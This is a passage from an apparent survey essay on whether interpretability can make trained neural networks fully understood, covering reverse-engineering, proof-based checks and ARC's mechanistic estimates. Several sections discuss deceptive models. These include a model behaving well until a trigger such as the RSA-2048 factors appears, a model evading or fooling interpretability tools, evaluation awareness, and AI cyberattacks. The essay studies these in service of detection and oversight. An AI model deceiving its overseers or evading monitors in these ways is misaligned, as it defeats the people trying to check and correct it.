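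HRAD's assurance that no subsystem works against the rest covers the whole system, so matching it takes at least level 4. But a tool at this level is reliable only if the model is not deceptive, and the tool cannot establish that. Hubinger therefore expected the decisive change at level 6, where developers could train out some precondition of deception before any deception appears. For example, if a model must plan far ahead to deceive its trainers, developers could make sure it never learns to plan that far. The method fails if a model can deceive without the precondition. Hubinger mentions that a model with short-term aims might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so act much like one with long-term aims.

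Hubinger thought level 7 was harder because the tools have to withstand an intelligent opponent. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model, however, could adopt a general policy of behaving well until something very strange happens and then reconsidering everything, without knowing how its own parameters encode its thoughts. Gradient descent has some advantages over the model, since it acts directly on the parameters and training uses far more computation than running the model. Hubinger still judged the model to be the more dangerous opponent, and suspected that people could understand a deceptive model only by watching it develop. ARC's researchers also plan to watch models develop, partly because of the scrambling problem. They want to record each new structure as training adds it, before it becomes unreadable.

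On this scale, a reading that matched all of HRAD's assurances would have to reach level 7, or level 6 with a precondition that is necessary for deception. It would also have to remain valid after further learning, which adds to the difficulty. A reading at any level describes only the parameters at the time, and developers may continue training the network afterwards.

### Reading a network piece by piece

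A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether anyone could meet the completeness requirement. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about an AI without relying on another system, no one can achieve it, because an AI that deals with the world absorbs more of its detail than a human mind can hold.

A supporter of full reverse-engineering might require only that a person could answer any particular question, given plenty of time and the ability to look up details. The commenter replies that a perfect answer to even one question still depends on all the details, because the person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network would make the answer wrong. The supporter could then settle for answers that are merely much more reliable than those from cruder methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that two properties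 of real networks make it hard in practice. When researchers ablate one part, others may compensate, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the network supports, as one head in the sorting network did. The commenter also sees little reason to call the programme ambitious if this is all its supporters want.

Certainty about one answer requires a claim about the whole network, but researchers can sometimes rule out interference from a part without understanding it. Suppose the parts they understand put a safe answer 5 points ahead of a dangerous one, and a calculation shows that all the other parts together can change the gap by at most 3. The safe answer then stays at least 2 points ahead, whatever the other parts do. The difficulty is showing this for every relevant input, including those no one has tried.

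In 2020, Filan and Shah argued about whether one person needs to understand everything. Shah doubted that people could understand a large network mechanistically. Even after a long training in computer science, Shah did not understand a laptop at that level, though people had designed laptops to be understood and written good teaching materials about them. Filan answered that a system need only be transparent to its developers, and that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them. Different people understand different subsystems, and someone understands how they fit together. Their knowledge of each subsystem has to be nearly complete but can have gaps. For instance, engineers can treat component failures as random errors at a uniform rate and still be basically right about the machine.

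Shah then withdrew the example, explaining that it was meant to show how hard mechanistic understanding is, not that one person must have all of it. Shah still worried that any simplified description of a subsystem leaves something out, and that when people stack such descriptions, the omissions can hide a problem. Filan suggested retraining each subsystem separately to fit its description more closely. With luck, any remaining errors would then be unrelated to one another and would make the system work less well without causing a catastrophe.

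Filan's reply deals with the limits of a single mind, since a team can divide the work, but it is less convincing about hidden structure. Engineers can treat a laptop's faults as random because no process selected those faults to work together. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters at once, so errors that look unrelated may be connected. The ARC researcher shares Soares's worry that harmless-looking parts could be deceptive in combination, and so wants an analysis whose pieces are simple and cannot "conspire". Checking parts separately can fail in electronics too, since comparing each component of Bird and Layzell's oscillator with a data sheet would not have revealed the radio.

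Shah accepted that developers could understand networks the way laptop makers understand laptops if they built them the same way, by training small modules that each do one thing, making sure they understood them, and then assembling larger modules out of those. This would be close to transparency by design. Filan was instead researching how to make trained networks more modular and how to identify the modules afterwards. With his approach, people would still have to establish where one module ends and the next begins, and whether their description leaves out anything that passes between modules.

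## The case for fully reverse-engineering trained networks

A compiler translates readable source code into binary instructions for a machine, and someone who has only the binary can sometimes work back to readable code. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed doing the same to language models. They hoped this would help people explain models' existing safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes their proposal in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

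Chris Olah already held this view in 2019, when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger described it that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the account was his own interpretation. Olah imagined turning a network into code that people could understand and that was faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He thought this was possible because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and people willing to make the effort could inspect every neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), his former colleague Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are legible even in very large models.

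In Olah's view, the simplest networks are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they have no room for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. He expected more capable networks to be clearer again, and had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to read than the older and weaker AlexNet. Extrapolating in 2019 from systems far below human level, he expected the improvement to continue up to roughly human-level ability, after which a network's concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people. If so, interpretability would work well at about the time people most needed it.

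### What people could do with a full reading

Olah listed four ways interpretability could make AI safer. The first was auditing, in which developers would check what a network had learned before releasing it. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could throw it away and try again. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at cases the network gets wrong. The aim was to find problems reliably rather than by luck. Hubinger adds that auditing helps most when the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools.

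Another use was to design models deliberately. Machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques and keep the ones that score best. If they understood why a model worked, they could use that knowledge to improve it and would know more about how it might fail. Olah also expected this understanding to change attitudes, and used bridges as an analogy. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

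Developers could also use interpretability during training to give the network feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. A network trained this way may learn only to look right to the people inspecting it, a danger that Olah and his co-authors saw and Yudkowsky later stressed.

Olah's last and most unusual idea was to use networks as microscopes. Developers would train a network to predict data, then look inside it to learn what it had discovered about the world. People would decide what to do with this knowledge, and the AI would take no actions. A microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of languages it had learned instead of translations. Olah thought that AI agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he placed most of his hopes in the other three uses.

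Olah also wanted fewer machine learning researchers to chase benchmark scores and more to catalogue the circuits in existing networks. He founded the journal *Distill* partly to help researchers get academic credit for such work, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study complicated networks of connections. He accepted that better understanding would probably speed up AI development. But he expected this only if deliberate design worked better than automated trial and error, and in that case he thought the gain in safety would outweigh the harm.

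### A check before release

Under Filan's 2020 proposal, developers would screen an AI before deployment, using their mechanistic understanding of it to determine whether it had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. They could not leave this to training, because training uses simulated situations and some real ones are impossible to simulate. Filan's example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew. Developers could not show a network those factors during training, but the network could easily check them by multiplication if they ever appeared. It could therefore behave well until then and differently afterwards.

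Filan did not want the check to depend on another neural network, unless that network had already been made transparent and verified. Developers would also need to know what to look for, so Filan wanted a theory of agents whose definitions could be applied to a system's structure before anyone ran it. A definition of an agent as something whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming it pursues a goal would not be enough, because someone would have to watch the system behave first. Filan's proposal therefore replaces only part of HRAD. Interpretability would provide the facts about a network, but developers would still need something like HRAD's theory to judge which facts were dangerous.

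Shah objected that even if Filan's research on modular networks worked perfectly, an AI whose developers understood its mechanisms might cost 100 times as much as one they had not examined. Filan replied that nobody really knew how hard it was to understand those mechanisms, because few people had tried.

Five years later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a date for a check of this kind. He wants a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment is working. Amodei doubts that behaviour alone can reveal deception, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also hopes that looking inside models would let developers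 block every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) instead of discovering them one at a time.

Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he worried that people might not have that long, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

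The target date is now a few weeks away. Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention the target. In it, Anthropic calls interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments and says that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. This is real progress towards the brain scan, but to show that the tools detect most problems, Anthropic would also need to know how many they miss. Its interpretability team has also moved away from trying to understand networks fully, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that it is plausible that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, years before the dates Amodei was willing to bet on.

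### Why some researchers still want full understanding

Leo Gao defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its move to pragmatic work. Gao compares behavioural experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs, guessing what is wrong, and repeating. Each attempt gives only a little information, which may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, and often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most where different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming may behave just like one that is not.

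Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI, which may look very different from current models. Developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when a change in the technology would undermine it. Without that knowledge, they are like people who fix a program by changing settings until it works and have no idea when it will break again. Gao says many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

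A commenter on the DeepMind team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that researchers who insist on a plan for impact may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. This is a good reason for some people to do open-ended research, but it gives less reason to expect a discovery before a particular kind of AI arrives.

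Gao thinks researchers can tell whether ambitious interpretability work is succeeding, even though every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. They can use the hardest test on which their methods score above zero, improve the methods, and then move to a harder test. Gao's team took such a step when it tested whether a circuit was enough to explain a behaviour by replacing all activations outside the circuit with averages. Earlier work had averaged over examples of the task, and those averages can still carry information about it. Gao's team averaged over the model's whole pretraining data, which removes more of that information, although the test is still weaker than causal scrubbing.

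A researcher who adopts a harder test may do excellent work and get a result that looks no more impressive than an older result on an easier test. Gao therefore wants the field to give more credit for rigour. Harder tests also give the same score of zero to a method that has nearly succeeded and one that is nowhere close. Easier tests can measure progress, but they do not show how far away full understanding is.

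Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Patterns that recur in it might make GPT-2 easier to understand, so even a method that takes too many resources to use on the largest models could help researchers eventually understand them. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits make it worth attempting.

### Replies to the sceptics

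Many machine learning researchers doubt that interpretability is worth the effort. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers the objections he hears most often, including that the best networks are too complex for any useful explanation. He replies that a network is a closed, deterministic system that people built, so it should be easier to understand than a living thing, and biologists have not given up. He is right that researchers have far better access than biologists, since they can read and change every value in a network. But people built the training process, not the mechanism it produced. Biologists can also make great progress without having to show that no hidden part of an organism works against the rest.

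Other sceptics say that engineering needs results more than theories. Potts answers that epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved AI, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) led to better state space models, a rival to the transformer.

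A related objection draws on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computation eventually beat methods built around human knowledge. Potts replies that using interpretability findings need not mean putting human knowledge into a model. For example, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found more scalable ways to do it, which helped models handle much longer texts. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense". It is a good argument for studying networks, but none of his examples required understanding a whole network.

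Potts concedes most on safety, where he had no success story for interpretability as of August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, analysing the model's internals had not helped anyone foresee or fix the problem. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

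This concession is now somewhat out of date. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and organisations. Such work can show what a model was "thinking" when it acted, but it happens after the event, so it does not provide the early warning that Potts found missing.

### Which benefits need complete understanding

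Supporters think that making trained networks transparent could be better than designing transparent AI. Most importantly, it applies to the AI that people are actually building, while MIRI never produced a transparent alternative. A trained network may also have learned things that no designer knew, which is why Olah hoped to use networks as microscopes. Finally, examining a finished system can reveal mistakes that don't appear in its design.

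Many of these benefits need only partial understanding. A scientist who finds one new fact inside a network can test it by experiment without understanding the rest. An engineer can improve one component, and a debugger is useful even if it finds only a single bug. Amodei himself says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and his target of detecting most problems allows for missing some.

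Auditing can also begin without a full account of the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked this recognition to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much the recognition had changed the model's behaviour.

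Complete understanding matters more when developers want to rule a problem out, or to train against what they find. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that pragmatic methods are limited by the danger Yudkowsky described, that a model will learn to evade the detector. With a deeper understanding, developers could instead correct the cause of the bad behaviour, and their tools might be harder to evade. This is the best argument for the ambitious programme, but gaps in the explanation would also do the most damage in these cases, since training could shift the problem into whatever part of the model the developers had not understood.

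Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find good explanations for many small regions of the possible inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. Such explanations could still be enough for safety if the regions together included every input the AI might encounter. Filan's example shows how hard that condition is to meet, because one region would have to include the factors of RSA-2048 before anyone knew them.

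## The case for explanations checked by calculation or proof

A complete explanation of a large network might be too long for anyone to read, but it could still be useful if a computer could check it. Checking an argument is usually much easier than finding one. A short program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, no matter who or what produced it. Some researchers therefore want explanations that let a computer calculate how well a network performs, whether or not they help people understand it.

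The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) goes furthest in this direction. It proposes explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The paper contrasts this approach with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek.

### A persuasive explanation with a gap

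The best-known explanation of a small network was for human readers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For each number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of values of w, all of them whole multiples of 2π/113. It then combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

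cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The score the network gives to a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those values of w. If c is the right remainder, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns around the circle, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum. For a wrong answer, the cosines don't all equal 1, so the total is lower. Removing one of these values of w made the network worse, while removing other values did no harm.

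The network learned this rule without being taught any trigonometry. But the rule requires multiplication, and the network's neurons can only add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network computed the products, but did not fully explain how. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues explained how a related family of networks does it. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate an integral that equals the quantity the network needs. Yip and colleagues found this while looking for a short proof of the networks' accuracy, which they could not get while part of the computation remained unexplained.

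### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A good explanation should produce a short proof and a figure close to the network's real accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Only 64⁴ lists are possible, or about 16.8 million, so they could measure the true accuracy by trying them all. It averaged 99.92%. The mechanism resembles that of the sorting network. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it, and each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

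The theorems all have the same form:

C(M) ≤ average over all inputs of f(correct answer, M's answer)

Here M is the network and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is a calculation on the network's parameters. The researchers prove once that C never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this design, then run C on a particular network. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

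At one extreme, C runs the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. At the other, C returns zero, a lower bound that holds for every network and is therefore useless. A better option uses the fact that, for a given largest number and last number, the network's margin in favour of the right answer is, apart from a positive multiplier, a sum with one term for each number in the list. If order is ignored, the sum for the list 20, 5, 9, 12 is the average of the sums for 20, 5, 5, 12 and for 20, 9, 9, 12. If the network gets both of those lists right, it must get the first one right too. So C only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order.

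Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the network's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size. Gross and colleagues assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever value would reduce the network's performance most.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
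| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for keeping related quantities together | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify another part of the network and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is good evidence that understanding a network can replace a great deal of testing. But five percentage points is a lot if the aim is to exclude rare failures. The second proof can't rule out errors on about 790,000 lists, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

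Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified account of attention was closer to what the network did. Proofs can therefore measure faithfulness as well as accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them this way to compare explanations found by any other method.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) used proofs to check explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task related to modular addition. Earlier published explanations of such networks had passed the field's usual tests but left out too much to support a proof that guaranteed anything useful. The paper's fuller explanation supported a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The gaps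 in the earlier explanations are a good reason to want stricter tests.

### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was error with no recognisable structure. In the transformers that pick the largest number, one pattern in the table of attention scores, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. Replacing the table with this pattern introduces little error. But the network produces the table by multiplying several matrices, and a shorter proof would have to avoid the full multiplication by simplifying each matrix, which introduces a small error each time.

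In the real network, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for 100.

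Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. This would be a serious problem for large models, where errors pass through many layers. The transformers they studied had one layer and no ordinary neurons. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee for an estimate of what typically happens.

### Estimates that match sampling

ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has pursued mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's performance deduced from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. It has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. The person or program making the estimate can treat errors as unrelated if a search has found no connection between them, so a hundred errors of size 1 count as a total error of about 10 rather than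 100. However, an estimate, unlike a proof, can be wrong.

ARC wants estimates mainly for events too rare to appear in tests. Suppose that an AI causes a catastrophe only when three things go wrong together, and each happens on one input in a million. If the AI's structure shows that the three are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

(1/1,000,000)³ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to find one catastrophe. A tester who knows the structure would need only about 3 million to estimate the three chances separately, and a better understanding of each might reduce that number.

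These estimates are very cautious because they cannot rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. For example, an analysis of a network might suggest that its average output is 0, but a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs are then tested and all give 1. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those hundred inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimate can change once someone supplies it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it relies partly on judgement to decide which methods qualify.

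Its goal is to do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The average of N random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every network design, some mechanistic estimator achieves

average over c of (estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance for c

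in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times. The estimator receives the network's parameters and an explanation whose length is at most proportional to theirs. The letter c stands for part of the input, which works like a question about the network. Without it, the "explanation" could simply state the network's average output for the estimator to copy. An explanation that helps with randomly chosen questions has to contain something about how the network works. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that this principle could even provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

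ARC wants to match sampling on every possible network, including those with almost no structure to exploit. This may seem a low standard, since testers already use sampling, but ARC expects that a method that meets it would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The estimator does not have to check that its explanation is true. In the version ARC hopes to use, a second algorithm follows the training process and produces the explanation as the network develops, using about as much compute as training. The estimates should then be accurate on average over the randomness in training. Developers would have to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation, which a proof would not require.

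### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used very small networks to test how far complete understanding can go. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each network in one family takes a list of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest network in this family that ARC describes has two neurons and ten parameters. It takes only two numbers, so it has to output the position of the smaller one.

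Call the numbers x and y, in the order the network reads them. After a rescaling that does not affect its answers, the network works like this:

- After reading x: u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x).
- After reading y: u′ = max(0, y − pu + qv) and v′ = max(0, −y + ru − sv).
- Output: Δ = Bv′ − Au′. The network chooses the second position if Δ is positive and the first if it is negative.

The letters p, q, r, s, A and B stand for positive numbers learned in training. If p, q, r and s were all 1, then u′ would be max(0, y − x) and v′ would be max(0, x − y). Δ would be positive exactly when x was larger than y, and the network would never make a mistake. ARC hand-built a version that does this.

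In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. If x is positive, there are three cases:

- If y is less than px, only v′ is above zero, and Δ = B(rx − y). This is positive, which is correct because y is smaller than x.
- If y is greater than rx, only u′ is above zero, and Δ = A(px − y). This is negative, which is correct because y is larger than x.
- If y is between px and rx, both are above zero, and Δ = (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y.

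The network can go wrong only in the last case, where Ap + Br must equal A + B for it to always be right. Training made the two sums equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Negative values of x give three similar cases.

This is enough to predict how often the network fails. If every pair (x, y) is a point on a graph, the correct answer changes at the line y = x. The network's answer changes at a line whose slope differs from the correct one by about 1/2,048, which makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same in every direction, so the chance of landing in the gap is its share of a full turn. There is one gap for positive x and one for negative x:

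2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this. A tester would have needed tens of thousands of samples to get an equally precise answer.

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether such an explanation is complete. The method adds up everything that still looks like luck, measured in bits. A fact that had a probability P of being true by chance costs log₂(1/P) bits, so a coin flip costs 1 bit and a match to one part in 2,048 costs 11. The costs for this network are:

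- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger, the one on x or the one on y, in each of the four cases where only one neuron is above zero.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. The prediction is almost exact, so the network's accuracy adds practically nothing more. (The 4 bits in the middle arguably shouldn't count, because those comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s.)

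Forty bits of surprise corresponds to a probability of about one in a trillion in a network with random parameters, but training selects parameters because they work. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied. ARC did not measure that number here, but it thinks 40 is plausible, because training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. If an explanation left far more surprise than training could account for, it would be missing some reason why the network works.

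### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC understood the ten-parameter network by going through its cases one at a time. Both the number of cases and the surprise from checking them all grow exponentially as the network processes more numbers. ARC also studied a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, using approximate symmetries to cover several cases at once. The researchers' estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand this network, though they are less sure than before. They also used what they learned to build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

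The next network they studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Part of it is easy to understand. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous record, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. If the list starts 3, 7, 5, neuron 2 goes from 0 to 3 to 7, while neuron 4 goes from 3 to 4 to 0. At each step the network adds the two to get the current record and compares the next number with it.

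Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the record and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out one recent number from the record. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the record only if that number was the largest, and the record then drops to the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

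The explanation covers only the first five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to parts of their hand-built network. Their descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. They therefore could not calculate the network's accuracy. ARC challenged others to calculate it as efficiently as random sampling and said that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough".

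Readers have since made some progress on the 432-parameter network. One found that four neurons depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. Another noticed that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the two largest is replaced with zero, and that it encodes the answer differently depending on which of the two comes first. That reader then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the network to a chain of much simpler calculations. Neither reader has yet produced the estimate ARC asked for.

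ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to understand these networks first. Supporters of full reverse-engineering might reply that small networks can be unusually confusing. Olah expected networks that lack room for the right concepts to rely on muddled substitutes, and ARC's tidy version of the 432-parameter network needed six more neurons than the trained one has. That may explain some of the difficulty, but a complete account of a language model would have to include its cramped and muddled parts too, and would have to cover billions of parameters.

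### Networks before training

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random parameters and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The first layer shows how to calculate an average without running the network. Each neuron there adds up independent inputs that follow bell curves, so its total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that depends only on the neuron's parameters. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero, which makes its average output exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

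In later layers, the distributions are no longer exactly bell-shaped and the neurons are no longer independent, so the method carries a description of the activations from layer to layer. This description includes their averages, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more precision, how larger groups do. For a network with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same high precision. With 256 neurons in each of four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much.

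The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Random sampling with N samples gives almost no information about an event much rarer than 1/N. Wu and colleagues used the computation needed for 5,695 samples to estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than that limit, with a typical error below 30%. They also trained a small network using their estimates in place of sample inputs, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Such training could make a model avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training examples.

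All this depends on the parameters being random. In a trained network, particular combinations of many neurons can matter a great deal, and the method would ignore most of them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so ARC still needs a way to update the explanation after each step of training, which it expects to be much harder. By November 2025 it had made substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of parameters is trained, but had not finished.

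Even for random networks, the method's advantage over sampling shrinks as layers are added, and some versions did worse than sampling by eight hidden layers. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which runs programming contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, noting that methods for trained networks would be "remarkably hard". The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's summary written with help from a language model, reports that one new mechanistic method cut the error of an earlier version by 77% but still had about eight times the error of sampling with carefully arranged inputs. Some of the best entries combined the two approaches, using a partial analysis of the network to correct the samples.

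The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. Its networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was an eighth of what it had been in the first phase, while the computing budget still allowed about 65,000 ordinary samples per network, so the new rules should have favoured mechanistic methods.

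Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that everything a computation does very likely has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. If that is true, an automatic search comparable to training could explain what training produced. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, but considers the work worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. He also sees a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

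### Replacing the network with code

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using a neural network only to discover a method. Automated interpretability tools would convert what the network had learned into ordinary code, which would run in its place. Another AI would look for a proof that the code met a specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the one that found the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

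This proposal comes close to transparency by design, since the finished system would be a program with known properties. It also avoids the problem of faithfulness, because if the code provably does what people want, it doesn't matter whether the network did it the same way. ARC's hand-built networks are a small example of the benefit, since each was more accurate than the trained network that inspired it.

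In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues tested a method for automatically extracting programs from neural networks. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 programming tasks, converted the networks' internal states into whole numbers or true-or-false values, and searched for simple formulas connecting each state to the next. This produced working Python programs for 32 of the tasks. Sorting, adding and counting suit this method because a short program can do them. Much of what a language model does has no known short program, and code that reproduced all of it could be as long and as hard to understand as the network.

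### What the proof would be about

Proving that a system is safe requires an exact definition of "safe". An exact definition was easy to give for the networks that pick the largest number. Gross and colleagues note that their method works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but nobody has a formal specification of harm to people. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on who reads it, what they do next and how other people respond. A proof would need a mathematical model of all this, and it would not cover harms that the model left out.

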